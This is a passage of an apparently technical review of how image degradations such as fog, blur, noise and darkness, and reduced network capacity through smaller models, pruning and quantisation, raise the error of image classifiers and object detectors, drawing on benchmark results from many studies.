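For small drones at level 4, the clear-trained detector lost 0.458, and fog training recovered 0.230, about half of the loss. At level 9, fog training recovered less than a tenth. Most of the loss came from missed drones. At level 4, the clear-trained detector found 18.7 per cent of all drones, compared with 76.0 per cent after fog training. At level 9, the figures were 1.0 and 25.1 per cent. Both detectors placed boxes well on the drones they found, with an average IoU of about 0.75.

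The fog formula helps to explain why training stops working. It treats the centre of the frame as the most distant point. On a full frame of 1920 by 1080 pixels, it preserves about 11 per cent of the contrast there at level 0, 1.9 per cent at level 4 and 0.2 per cent at level 9. Each pixel has 256 possible brightness values, so even a black drone at the centre against a white sky would differ from the sky by only about 29 steps at level 0, five at level 4 and half a step at level 9. Rounding to whole steps removes most of what is left. Many drones were near the centre because the camera operators were following them, so the images with the thickest fog contained almost no trace of those drones.

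The fog-trained detector was trained and tested on the same kind of artificial fog, so real fog could reduce its advantage. The scores also depend on how the researchers added the fog. When Levy Birkental and colleagues spread it evenly over the frame, the clear-trained detector scored 0.114 at level 9 instead of 0.022. They call the results for small drones provisional.

Another of their tests created a mismatch between training and test images without any fog. The detector was trained on frames reduced to 640 by 640 pixels, and they tested it on frames of 1280 by 1280. Its recall for small drones in clear air fell from 94.7 to 91.7 per cent, despite the extra detail.

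### The argument, premise by premise

The proof and the retraining experiments support the following argument for the trend that Yang and colleagues assert:

1. Degradation cannot add information about the scene, and it often removes some.
2. If it removes information that matters to the decision, the lowest possible error rises.
3. A network's decision rule suits the kind of images it learned from, which are often mostly clear.
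4. Degradation makes an image less like those.
5. Error therefore usually rises when an image gets worse.

The first two premises follow from the mathematics. The third and fourth are empirical, and they fail for the network that did better on blurred photographs than on sharp ones. A higher error floor also doesn't necessarily raise a network's error. If a network errs 20 per cent of the time and the floor rises from 2 to 5 per cent, the network's error rises only if it was using the evidence that disappeared. Degrading an image therefore tends to raise error, but does not always do so.

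### If processing adds no information, why does it sometimes help?

Software that removes fog or noise has only the degraded image to work from, so it can't add information about that particular scene. Yet removing fog with the dark channel prior raised a detector's score in Panwar and colleagues' simulated fog. This is partly because restoration makes a foggy image look more like the clear images the network was trained on, much as subtracting 1 repairs the shifted inputs.

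If so, restoration should help networks trained on clear images most and those trained on foggy images least. Pouladi, Ahsani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog*, using three sizes of the detector YOLO11. They replaced between none and all of the clear training images with foggy versions, then tested each detector on foggy images with and without restoration by DehazeFormer. For detectors trained only on clear images, restoration consistently improved mAP, though not to the level reached in clear air. For detectors trained with fog, restoration often changed the scores very little, and in some cases made them slightly worse.

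They then used the detectors to follow drones through video. Their tracking score is one minus the total of misses, false alarms and identity mix-ups, divided by the number of drone appearances. A perfect tracker scores 1, and one that reports nothing scores 0. In the thickest fog, the middle-sized detector with a tracker called ByteTrack scored:

| Video | Clear training, foggy | Clear training, restored | Fog training, foggy | Fog training, restored |
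|---|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | 0.000 | 0.639 | 0.771 | 0.759 |
| 03 | 0.250 | 0.810 | 0.940 | 0.760 |
| 06 | 0.140 | 0.485 | 0.960 | 0.645 |
| 10 | 0.007 | −0.157 | 0.168 | 0.179 |

In the first three videos, restoration improved the detector trained on clear images and worsened the one trained on fog. The largest detector followed this pattern less consistently. In video 02, restoration lowered its score after clear training from 0 to −0.578, which indicates many false reports, but raised its score after training on fog alone from 0.181 to 0.711. Restoration may therefore be useful when retraining is impossible, but its effect is hard to predict.

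Pei and colleagues found a similar result for classification. In their thickest haze, removing the haze raised the accuracy of the network trained on clear images from 33.0 to 43.0 per cent, far below the 67.8 per cent achieved by training on hazy images. Correcting mild fish-eye distortion lowered accuracy from 25.4 to 20.0 per cent.

In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) advise against restoring images when the degradation is known. They recommend simulating the degradation on clean images and training a classifier on the results. If the degradation is unknown, they would keep the classifier fixed and tune the restoration to reduce the classifier's errors.

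Their case against restoration assumes the best possible classifier, but real classifiers learn from a limited number of examples. Turgeman and Tirer (2025), in *Does the Data Processing Inequality Reflect Practice?*, prove that processing can help such classifiers even without any mismatch. The data processing inequality is the principle that processing a signal cannot increase the information in it. They study the same two bell curves as in the example above, but with many numbers per input. Their classifier estimates the average input of each class from training examples and assigns a new input to the class whose average is nearer.

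For inputs of 2,000 numbers, with noise of 1 and class averages three units apart, the best possible error is 6.7 per cent. With 1,000 training examples per class, the formula gives the classifier an error of about 10.6 per cent. If each input is reduced to 1,000 numbers in a way that keeps the whole difference between the classes and discards only noise, the error drops to about 8.8 per cent, because the classifier has fewer quantities to estimate. This advantage shrinks towards zero as the training set grows.

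Turgeman and Tirer found the same pattern with real networks. When they trained and tested a classifier on equally noisy photographs, removing the noise first reduced its errors, with the largest relative gain at intermediate training-set sizes. The denoiser was trained on 15,000 other photographs, so it added information about what photographs generally look like, though a version trained without clean photographs gave similar results.

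### Why can mild compression be harmless?

Compression discards information, but that information may be irrelevant to the task. According to Liu and colleagues, degradation leaves the Bayes error of a yes-or-no decision unchanged if and only if no degraded image could have come from both an original that favours "yes" and one that favours "no". Compression that merges many slightly different photographs of a dog meets this condition if the question is whether the picture shows a dog. Fog violates the condition when it makes an occupied road look the same as an empty one.

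In *Deep Layers Beware*, Nayak and Friedland trained networks on JPEG images at a compression ratio of 0.3, which reduced the files to between 14 and 35 per cent of their original size. Accuracy fell only from 85.5 to 84.6 per cent on Caltech-256 and from 91.8 to 91.7 per cent on photographs of pets, but it fell from 96.2 to 85.2 per cent on CIFAR-10, whose pictures measure only 32 by 32 pixels. Because the networks learned from compressed images, a mismatch between training and test images cannot explain much of these losses.

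Very small pictures seem to contain little that a network could do without. The same may be true of a pedestrian 20 pixels tall, even in a large frame. Compression that is harmless for photographs filled by one object may therefore still cause errors in detecting distant people.

Noise reduced one classifier's accuracy from 96 to 79 per cent, and compressing the noisy images reduced it further, to 76 per cent.

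### What training on bad images costs

Training on degraded images often makes a network slightly worse on clear ones. In Pei and colleagues' experiments, mixing all levels of a degradation into the training set lowered accuracy on clear photographs from 81.0 per cent to 79.7 for haze and 76.2 for motion blur. Fog training lowered the drone detector's clear-air score by 9.1 per cent, and by 15 per cent for small drones. Levy Birkental and colleagues attribute this drop to false detections rather than misses, but both rose in their results, with precision falling from 97.1 to 94.6 per cent and recall from 91.9 to 89.6.

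The one-number example shows how reducing error on degraded images can raise it on normal ones. If half of the inputs are shifted by 1 and nothing indicates which ones, the best single threshold is 0.5, which gives an error rate of 8.0 per cent on both kinds of input. Compared with the original rule, this lowers the error on shifted inputs from 25 per cent but raises the error on normal inputs from 2.3 per cent. A foggy image usually contains other signs of fog, so a network with enough capacity could learn one rule for fog and another for clear air. The increase in error on normal images is therefore not inevitable. This is consistent with the proof, which concerns the best rule for each kind of image.

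### Where the damage enters the network

Pei and colleagues displayed the outputs of VGGNet-16 at five depths for several photographs. At the first two depths, the outputs distinguished objects less clearly for degraded images than for clear ones. At greater depths, the network often responded to the wrong regions, and it misidentified a dog in one underwater image as a raccoon. Pei and colleagues did not measure the damage at each depth, so the pictures suggest where the problem starts, but not that the early layers change the most.

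The trouble starts in the first layers because their small filters, 3 by 3 pixels in VGGNet-16, respond to edges and textures, which depend on differences between neighbouring pixels. Fog and blur shrink those differences, while noise adds false ones. For example, a unit might measure the difference in brightness across an edge, add a constant b = −30 and turn negative results into zero. A coat 100 brightness steps darker than the wall behind it gives an output of 70. In fog that lets through 22 per cent of the contrast, the difference falls to 22 steps and the output is zero. With strong noise, two neighbouring pixels on a plain wall can differ by more than 30 steps, so the unit responds to an edge that doesn't exist.

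Later layers receive only these outputs, so the data processing inequality also applies inside the network, as Turgeman and Tirer note. Once the early layers have discarded the coat's edge, no later layer can restore it. Retraining can change what the early layers discard. With b = −10, the same unit would give an output of 12 for the foggy edge, though it would also respond to weaker noise. Vasiljevic and colleagues found a broadly similar adjustment in their retrained networks, whose hidden-layer features changed little when the image was blurred.

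## How fast error rises as image quality falls

Yang and colleagues don't specify how fast error rises. Measured effects range from almost no change to complete failure, depending on the type and strength of the degradation and on the network's training data.

### The first measurements

In their 2016 study, Dodge and Karam took ten photographs from each of ImageNet's 1,000 categories and made distorted copies of all 10,000. They blurred the photographs with a Gaussian filter whose standard deviation ranged from 1 to 9 pixels. They added noise with a standard deviation of 10 to 100, on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 255. They also lowered the contrast by mixing each photograph with plain grey, and compressed the files with JPEG and JPEG 2000.

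Blur and noise reduced accuracy the most. Even moderate blur lowered it considerably in all four networks. At a noise level of 90, the networks averaged less than 20 per cent accuracy, although people could still recognise the objects easily. JPEG compression made little difference until the quality setting fell below 10 out of 100. Lower contrast also had little effect. Dodge and Karam suggest that the networks rely on textures, which blur removes.

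They also displayed the filter outputs of one network, VGG-16, for the photograph of the Persian cat. Blur hardly changed the outputs of the first layer but greatly changed those of the last convolutional layer, so a small early difference grew through the network. Noise activated many first-layer filters that the clean photograph had not.

### A shared test for classifiers

Results are hard to compare when each experimenter chooses different distortions. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, therefore published ImageNet-C, a fixed set of corrupted ImageNet photographs. It has 15 types of corruption in four groups:

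- Noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, the last of which changes scattered pixels completely.
- Blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom.
- Weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness.
- Digital: contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each type of corruption comes in five severities, which makes 75 versions of every photograph. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on them, so that the test measures how well a network handles damage that was not in its training data.

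They score a network against AlexNet, an early deep network from 2012. For one type of corruption, c, the corruption error is:

CE(c) = (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅)

Here E₁ to E₅ are the network's error rates at the five severities, and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. If AlexNet were wrong on 80 per cent of foggy photographs on average and another network on 60 per cent, the other network's corruption error for fog would be 75 per cent. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average over all 15 corruption types, and lower is better. A second version subtracts each network's error on clean photographs, so it measures only the increase in error.

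ResNet-50, a network with 50 layers, had an mCE of 76.7 per cent. Its corruption error was 57 per cent for brightness and 89 per cent for frosted glass. Corruption error is a network's error divided by AlexNet's error on the same corruption, so the higher figure means that ResNet-50 had a smaller advantage over AlexNet on frosted glass, not necessarily that frosted glass was the harder corruption.

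Many recent networks perform much better on ImageNet-C than earlier ones did. In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models on ImageNet-C and found that average accuracy stayed close to or above 60 per cent, with little decline from the mildest severity to the strongest. *DINOv3* (2025) reports that its general-purpose image network is more robust on ImageNet-C than the other models it compares.

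Li and colleagues doubt that such scores show an ability to handle the unexpected. Modern networks often learn from huge collections of web images, such as LAION, which already contain blurred, noisy and heavily compressed pictures. Accuracy fell much faster on six stranger distortions that Li and colleagues created, including mosaics of small pictures and overlaid stickers. Whatever its cause, the improvement is useful to someone whose images have ordinary blur, but it doesn't guarantee accuracy on types of damage that are rare on the web.

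Some recent systems still lose most of their accuracy. *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* tests classifiers that first score an image for concepts people can understand and then choose a label from those scores. One of the classifiers in *Concept Bottleneck Models in the Wild* (2026) had these accuracies:

| Severity | Motion blur | Gaussian noise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65% | 62% |
| 2 | 58% | 54% |
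| 3 | 44% | 40% |
| 4 | 28% | 23% |
| 5 | 20% | 9% |

### Detectors on the road and under water

*Benchmarking Robustness in Object Detection* (Michaelis, Mitzkus and colleagues, 2019) applied the same 15 corruptions to three detection datasets. It reports relative robustness, the share of a detector's clean-image score that remains, averaged over all corruptions and severities. Faster R-CNN kept 60 per cent of its score on Pascal VOC, a collection of fairly simple photographs, and 50 per cent on COCO. On Cityscapes, which shows German and other European streets, it kept only 33 per cent, as its mAP fell from 36.4 to 12.2.

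Michaelis and colleagues point out that Cityscapes contains many small objects. The Pascal VOC score is not quite comparable with the other two because it uses mAP@50, whereas COCO and Cityscapes use the stricter mAP@50:95. But the gap between COCO and Cityscapes is still large, so relative robustness measured on everyday photographs would have overestimated robustness on Cityscapes street scenes.

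Newer detectors can still fail badly under noise. Nabahirwa, Song and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Robustness of YOLO Models*, trained five versions of the YOLO detector on 7,000 underwater photographs of sea urchins, sea cucumbers, scallops and starfish. They then tested them on 1,000 others, with each distortion at one fixed strength. YOLOv12m, the best of the five, had these scores:

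| Test images | mAP@50 | Share of original score |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.770 | 100% |
| Greenish tint | 0.759 | 99% |
| Bluish tint | 0.739 | 96% |
| Low contrast | 0.712 | 92% |
| Sharpened, with higher contrast | 0.649 | 84% |
| Blur | 0.557 | 72% |
| Noise | 0.192 | 25% |

The noise was not extreme. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 10, the mildest level in Dodge and Karam's test, was added to images in which about 1 per cent of pixels were turned fully black or white. Nabahirwa and colleagues found that this combination disrupted edges and textures. Sharpening was meant to imitate clear water, but it hurt detection more than low contrast did. The detector had learned from murky photographs, so sharper images did not match its training data.

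### Finding people in the dark

The steepest decline comes from a test of detectors for drones that search for missing people. *AegisBench* (Vinaykumar and Kamasani, 2026) tested three detectors with different designs on two collections of aerial photographs, HERIDAL and SARD, after applying nine degradations at three severities each. Each detector kept the confidence threshold that worked best on clean images, as it would on a real flight.

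For low light, they reduced the amount of light and added the noise a sensor would produce. They measured the reduction in stops, where each stop halves the light. On SARD, the detectors found the following shares of people:

| Light lost | Light left | Faster R-CNN | RT-DETR | YOLOv11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 87.9% | 88.8% | 89.1% |
| 1.60 stops | 33% | 41.9% | 26.0% | 18.4% |
| 2.94 stops | 13% | 7.7% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
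| 4.47 stops | 4.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Vinaykumar and Kamasani compare the last level to dim dusk rather than full darkness. A lower threshold would not have helped the detectors, because mAP, which covers all thresholds, also fell almost to zero. Retraining YOLOv11 from two other random starting points changed its recall at the first level to 20.0 and 23.4 per cent, but its recall at the last level stayed at zero.

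On HERIDAL images with 1.60 stops less light, Faster R-CNN still detected 45.1 per cent of people while RT-DETR detected none, so the loss at the first level was not simply due to a lack of information.

When a detector still found someone, its box usually stayed on the person. Most errors were therefore missed people, and an operator who sees no boxes cannot tell whether the hillside is empty or the detector has failed. By contrast, the strongest level of glare on SARD also raised Faster R-CNN's false alarms from 33 to 655, while lowering its recall from 87.9 to 62.9 per cent.

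### Models that answer questions about pictures

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and produces a written answer. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 of these models on images altered in 49 ways, most of them at low, middle and high severity. On MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about pictures, the nine models in the main comparison answered 85 to 91 per cent of questions correctly when the images were unaltered.

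Depending on the model, between 64 and 91 per cent of mild alterations reduced performance by no more than one percentage point. A few had much larger effects. Mild frosted-glass blur lowered performance by 8.1 points on average, whereas severe darkening lowered it by only 1.6. The largest drops, up to 34 points, came from geometric distortion and from resampling, which changes the number of pixels in an image.

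These percentages understate how much visual information the models failed to use, because the models can answer many of the questions without any image. Molmo2-8B, for example, scored 40.0 per cent without images and 88.4 per cent with clean ones, a gain of 48.4 points. The worst alteration lowered its score by 33.9 points, or 70 per cent of that gain.

### Flat stretches and cliffs

Many of these curves have a flat stretch, a steep part and a floor, though not every experiment covers all three. The flat stretch is clearest for JPEG compression, where Dodge and Karam saw no significant loss between quality 100 and quality 20. Noise curves can also start flat. In *SwordBench* (2026), Gaussian noise visibly harmed CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, only at ImageNet-C severity 3 and above, and shot noise only at severity 4 and above.

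The concept-based classifier in the table above lost accuracy fastest at the middle severities. Under motion blur, its accuracy fell by 7 points between severities 1 and 2, 16 between 3 and 4, and 8 between 4 and 5. The searching drones had already lost more than half of their detections at the first level of darkness, so if there is a range where darkness has little effect, it must lie at milder levels than the test included. Their recall then levelled off only because it cannot fall below zero.

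The shape of the curve also depends on how the experimenter numbers the severity levels. Michaelis and colleagues tested a detector trained on clear Cityscapes images with artificial fog at densities (β) of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.02 per metre. By the formula in Panwar and colleagues' fog study, these correspond to visibilities of about 600, 300 and 150 metres. The mAP fell from 36.4 without fog to 30.2, 25.1 and 18.7. This looks like a steady decline of five or six points per step when plotted against step number, but the decline is steepest at the start when plotted against β, because the last 6.4-point drop took twice as much added fog as the first 6.2-point drop.

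Other severity scales are also a matter of choice. Aher set the five levels for driving clips at strengths of 0.08, 0.18, 0.35, 0.55 and 0.75, so the last two steps are twice as large as the first. Li and colleagues tuned their levels so that the easiest images were almost trivial and the hardest left either people or a current network guessing. For a test on images from six cameras around a car, Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (*RESBev*, 2026) chose severities that would avoid excessive drops in performance, so a slow rise in error on such a test partly reflects that choice.

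### Why the rankings disagree

The studies do not agree on which degradation is worst:

| Study | Task | Among the worst | Among the mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dodge and Karam | Labelling photographs | Blur, noise | Compression, low contrast |
| Nabahirwa and colleagues | Detecting sea animals | Noise | Colour tints |
| Vinaykumar and Kamasani, SARD | Finding people from the air | Low light | Rain |
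| Vinaykumar and Kamasani, HERIDAL | Finding people from the air | Low light, motion blur, rain | Glare |
| Saxena and colleagues | Answering questions | Resampling, elastic stretching | Darkening |

One reason is that different kinds of damage have no common unit of measurement. The amount of pixel change is a poor substitute. Michaelis and colleagues compared the average change in pixel values with a detector's relative robustness and found a correlation of 0.45 in the unexpected direction, meaning that corruptions that changed the pixels more tended to do slightly less harm. Fog and brightness alter the whole picture but leave local patterns intact, whereas impulse noise ruins those patterns while changing few pixels.

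Contrast alone is no better at predicting error. In the drone test, the strongest artificial smoke and the strongest dust left almost the same contrast, but YOLOv11 found 39.1 per cent of the people on SARD through smoke and only 5.8 per cent through dust. The smoke and dust also differed in colour and patchiness, and the dust added grain. Vinaykumar and Kamasani did not test which of these differences mattered.

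The size of the objects relative to the frame can also reverse a ranking of degradations. Rain was the mildest of the nine degradations on SARD, where YOLOv11 found 85.5 per cent of people, but in rain on HERIDAL it found only 5.6 per cent. The software scaled streaks and blur to the size of the frame, so a severe motion blur was 100 pixels long in HERIDAL's large frames and 16 pixels long in SARD's small ones. Most people in both collections were of similar size in pixels, and the HERIDAL blur was longer than most of the people it covered. A carmaker can therefore make little use of a figure for blur without knowing the height of the pedestrians in pixels.

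The harm a degradation does also depends on the training data. Saxena and colleagues found that turning a picture upside down did more harm than 39 of their 42 high-severity corruptions, and that inverting the colours reduced performance by 10.1 points. Both changes are exactly reversible and lose no information, so the models presumably failed because they had learned from upright pictures in normal colours. The same degradations could rank differently for a network trained on different images.

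The network's design could also matter. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites a test by Tu and colleagues of 84 versions of CLIP, in which the type of image network strongly affected how much blur hurt performance. The question-answering models often performed well under severe noise, but CLIP did not. In *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (2026), CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet-C was between 13.0 and 14.4 per cent for the three kinds of noise, compared with 55.0 per cent for changed brightness.

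### Would a person have seen it?

If a network fails on a degraded image that people can still recognize, it is failing to use information that is there, but if people fail too, the necessary information may be gone. In *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, Dodge and Karam (2017) compared 15 people with three networks on photographs of ten dog breeds. They excluded one person who did very poorly on clean photographs. Each person or network started with the most blurred or noisy version of a test photograph and got a clearer one only after a wrong answer.

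People and networks were about equally accurate on clean photographs, but people were far more accurate on distorted ones, even after the networks had trained on the same kind of distortion. The test used only 200 photographs, and people and networks came to it with different experience. The networks had already trained on all 1,000 ImageNet categories, which include the breeds in the test, while people had a lifetime of seeing things blurred or in poor light.

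By 2025, the best networks had caught up with people on some tests. Li and colleagues showed 19 people distorted photographs for 2.5 seconds each and asked them to sort each into one of 16 categories. In most conditions, the best model matched or beat the best person, and its lead was largest when stickers or geometric shapes hid parts of the object. People still did better on the strongest version of a distortion that breaks the picture into bent vertical lines. Because this compares the best of 58 models with the best of 19 people, it doesn't show how a typical network performs.

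Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, approached the problem of severity scales by using people as the measuring instrument. They took existing results for 65 combinations of distortion and strength and ranked each combination by how far it lowered human accuracy. For a distortion d, their score is:

Δ = (average for d − average for undistorted images) / s

The averages are of human accuracy in log-odds, and s is the spread between people on undistorted images. A blur and a loss of contrast with the same Δ are about equally hard for people, whatever their physical settings. People did no better than chance in 11 of the 65 combinations, and Xu and colleagues leave out the hardest group because comparisons there are not very informative.

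The networks were usually more accurate than people on images with little or no distortion, but people often did better under strong blur. Human accuracy also varied less across kinds of distortion. People tended to make mistakes on the same images as other people, but less often on the same images as the networks. Li and colleagues also found weak agreement between models and people, with scores between 0 and 0.4 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same images. A car's network may therefore miss a pedestrian whom the driver can easily see.

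### Artificial damage and real weather

Most of the numbers above come from tests on good images that were degraded with software. The scene stays the same, so any change in error must come from the degradation. Photos taken in real fog or darkness also differ from clear ones in their streets, traffic and people, and nobody can photograph the same moment in clear daylight for comparison.

Michaelis and colleagues checked their results against real driving images from BDD100K. A detector trained in clear weather scored 27.8 in clear weather, 27.6 in rain and 23.6 in snow. One trained by day scored 30.0 by day and 21.5 at night, so it kept 72 per cent of its score. These losses are far smaller than the two thirds lost on the artificially corrupted Cityscapes images. But the label "rainy" often meant only a wet road, and the artificial test included severe noise and blur that the real images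 may not have had. The night score is also an average over several object classes, so it could hide a larger loss for pedestrians, who have no lights as cars do.

Testing whether a remedy that works on artificial image damage also works on real damage is a more demanding check. Michaelis and colleagues added copies of the training images, rendered with the textures of paintings, to make the detector rely less on texture. None of the test corruptions appeared in training.

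| Test images | Score on clean images | Degraded, standard training | Degraded, painted copies added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, 15 artificial corruptions | 36.4 | 12.2 | 17.2 |
| Cityscapes, densest artificial fog | 36.4 | 18.7 | 26.2 |
| BDD100K, real night | 30.0 | 21.5 | 22.5 |
| BDD100K, real snow | 27.8 | 23.6 | 24.2 |

The remedy helped in every case, which supports Michaelis and colleagues' view that artificial and natural robustness are connected. The painted copies recovered 42 per cent of the loss in artificial fog and 21 per cent of the loss from the 15 corruptions, but on real images they recovered only about 12 per cent of the loss at night and 14 per cent in snow.

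Vinaykumar and Kamasani tested their YOLOv11 detector on 300 real drone photographs taken at dusk or at night. It found 2 of 759 people, almost as bad as its result on the darkest artificial images. They caution that the photographs showed lit city streets instead of the open country in SARD, and that they had no daytime photographs of the same places. Some of the failure may therefore have causes other than darkness.

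After further training on artificially darkened images, the detector's recall at the darkest artificial level, which the training had not included, rose from zero to 18.8 per cent. On the real night photographs, the detector found 4 people instead of 2.

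## What makes a model weaker, and what that costs

In the tests so far, the images got worse while the network stayed the same. Yang and colleagues also claim that a weaker network makes more errors. To test this, researchers need to keep the images fixed and change the network.

### Capacity, accuracy and speed

A network's capacity is the range of functions it can represent. Researchers cannot measure this directly in large networks, so they use substitutes such as the number of parameters, the number of layers and the number of bits per parameter.

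Parameter count is only a rough guide to a model's strength, because some architectures use their parameters better than others. In *Scaling Laws in the Tiny Regime*, Alnemari, Qureshi and Begrazadah (2026) compared plain convolutional networks with MobileNetV2, a design that saves computation. They tested both on CIFAR-100, a set of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in 100 categories. A plain network with 4.7 million parameters classified 75.3 per cent of the images correctly, while a MobileNetV2 with 19.8 million managed only 70.2 per cent.

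Better training data can raise accuracy without changing capacity. In *GTR*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained detectors of four sizes on COCO, with and without first training them on Objects365, a separate collection of annotated photographs. The scores are mAP@50:95, and the times are per image on a desktop graphics card.

| Parameters | COCO only | Objects365 first | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
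| 12.1 million | 50.7 | 53.6 | 1.2 ms |
| 22.7 million | 54.0 | 57.3 | 1.5 ms |
| 37.2 million | 55.5 | 58.9 | 1.9 ms |
| 46.5 million | 56.2 | 59.4 | 2.1 ms |

With the extra data, the detector with 22.7 million parameters beat the 46.5-million-parameter detector trained only on COCO. The gains were largest for small objects, which COCO defines as those covering fewer than 32 by 32 pixels. Their scores rose by 4.8 to 5.8 points, compared with at most 1.5 points for large objects. More training data may therefore help detect distant pedestrians as much as a much larger network would.

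A network's speed depends on how many operations it performs and how well they suit the chip, so a network with more parameters can be faster than one with fewer. On the same graphics card, Feng and colleagues' detector with 37.2 million parameters was slightly faster than a YOLO26 model with 25 million.

### Why cars run small networks

A camera that takes 30 images a second leaves 33 milliseconds to process each one. On DRIVE AGX Thor, a computer for vehicles, Feng and colleagues measured between 2.3 and 8.8 milliseconds per image, depending on the network's size and its task. If a car processed images from eight cameras one after another, the fastest network would need 18 milliseconds for a full set and the slowest would need 70, about twice the time available. Other tasks, such as finding lanes and estimating distances, may need the same processor.

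Jocher and colleagues mention that devices of this kind have tight power budgets as well as time limits. Every operation uses electricity, which turns into heat that the car must remove from the computer. A faster chip or more memory also raises the price of the car.

Models small enough to run on the smallest devices are much less accurate than large ones. Moothedath, Champati and Gross (2023), in *Online Algorithms for Hierarchical Inference in Deep Learning applications at the Edge*, describe a compressed MobileNet that takes up half a megabyte and classifies 39.5 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly. CoCa, which takes up gigabytes, reaches 91 per cent. The two models also differ in architecture and training, so the gap isn't due to size alone. A device can send its images to a model like CoCa over a network, but this adds delay and uses energy and bandwidth.

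### How low capacity raises error

The error of a trained network has three parts:

E(trained) = E(floor) + [E(best) − E(floor)] + [E(trained) − E(best)]

E(floor) is the Bayes error, the lowest error the images allow. E(best) is the error of the best function the network can represent. The first bracket, called the approximation error, is large when the network has too little capacity to come close to the ideal function. The second bracket is the error added because training never finds the best function exactly. There may be too few examples, some labels may be wrong, or the optimisation may stop at an imperfect solution.

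The earlier example with one number per image shows the approximation error. When half of the inputs were shifted by 1, the best single threshold had an error of 8.0 per cent. Suppose each input also comes with a second number indicating whether it was shifted. A model limited to one fixed threshold still cannot get below 8.0 per cent, however long it trains, but a model that can adjust its threshold according to the second number can reach 2.3 per cent. This is the Bayes error, so no model of any size can do better.

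More capacity therefore stops helping once the approximation error is small. If the images lack information, the error floor is high. If the training data are scarce or mislabelled, the second bracket dominates, and a larger network may even reproduce the labelling mistakes more faithfully. In Alnemari and colleagues' experiment, the largest plain network fitted its 50,000 training photographs very closely but still got 24.7 per cent of new ones wrong, so fitting the training data was no longer its main problem.

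### How error falls with size

Alnemari and colleagues trained 18 sizes of network five times each, keeping the training procedure the same within each family. Error fell roughly as a power of the number of parameters, N:

error ∝ N^(−α)

The exponent α was 0.156 for the plain networks and 0.106 for MobileNetV2, so doubling the parameters removed about 10 per cent of the plain networks' errors and 7 per cent of MobileNetV2's. At those rates, halving the errors would take about 85 times as many parameters for the plain networks and almost 700 times as many for MobileNetV2.

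The benefit of adding parameters also shrank as the networks grew. The smallest plain network, with 22,000 parameters, had an error of 58.3 per cent. Four successive increases in size, each nearly fourfold, reduced the error to 43.3, 33.5, 28.2 and 24.7 per cent. MobileNetV2 almost stopped improving, as growing it from 9.0 to 19.8 million parameters reduced its error by 0.14 percentage points. The larger version had 396 parameters for every training image.

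These exponents come from tests of two architectures on tiny photographs, and Alnemari and colleagues acknowledge that they tested too few sizes to distinguish a power law from other smooth curves. *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026) also warns that such exponents may not be universal. The 0.156 exponent is therefore not a reliable basis for predicting how many pedestrians a smaller detector would miss.

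Detectors show similar diminishing returns as they get larger. In Feng and colleagues' series with extra training data, the step from 12.1 to 22.7 million parameters added 3.7 points, and the step from 37.2 to 46.5 million added 0.5. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) found that ready-made detectors with more parameters generally did better on a military dataset, although the pattern changed for aerial images alone.

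Small networks do especially badly on hard categories. Between the smallest and largest plain networks, average accuracy rose from 78.3 to 94.0 per cent on the five easiest categories and from 10.2 to 52.6 per cent on the five hardest. The hard categories included pairs that look alike, such as boys and girls, or maples and oaks.

The two networks also often failed on different photographs. Of the photographs that at least one network misclassified, only 35 per cent were misclassified by both. If the large network had failed only where the small one did, the overlap would have been 42 per cent, so the small network must have correctly classified some photographs that the large one got wrong. Alnemari and colleagues conclude that developers should test a network at the size they will deploy, because a larger version's mistakes are a poor guide to the smaller one's.

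Confidence scores also changed with model size. The smallest plain network averaged 42.5 per cent confidence and was right 41.7 per cent of the time, while one with 1.2 million parameters averaged 83 per cent confidence and was right 71.8 per cent of the time. A confidence threshold chosen for one size may therefore be wrong for another.

### Pruning, quantisation and binarisation

Instead of training a small network from the start, developers can shrink a large one. Pruning removes weights that seem unimportant. A common procedure is:

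1. Train the full network.
2. Rank the weights, most simply by their absolute value.
3. Set the lowest-ranked weights to zero.
4. Train the remaining weights further so that they can compensate.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until enough weights are gone.

Pruning individual weights sets them to zero, but this saves little time because ordinary processors still carry out the multiplications. Developers can instead remove whole channels (filters and their outputs), which makes the layers smaller. Han, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning Robust and Efficient LiDAR Perception for Autonomous Driving*, tested both methods on PointRCNN, which detects road users in the cloud of points that a LiDAR, or laser scanner, records. The original model took 48.0 milliseconds per scan and used 408 megabytes of memory. Pruning individual weights cut the time to 47.0 milliseconds but raised memory use to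 440 megabytes, while removing channels cut them to 45.6 milliseconds and 331 megabytes.

Quantisation keeps all the weights but stores them less precisely. It represents each weight w as a whole number q multiplied by a shared scale s, so that w ≈ s·q. With 8 bits, weights between −1 and 1 can be stored as whole numbers from −127 to 127, with a scale of 1/127. A weight of 0.300 becomes 38, which stands for 0.299. With 4 bits, the whole numbers run from −7 to 7, and the same weight becomes 2, which stands for 0.286. An 8-bit weight takes a quarter of the memory of the usual 32-bit weight. Rounding reduces capacity because the network can no longer represent functions that depend on finer differences between weights.

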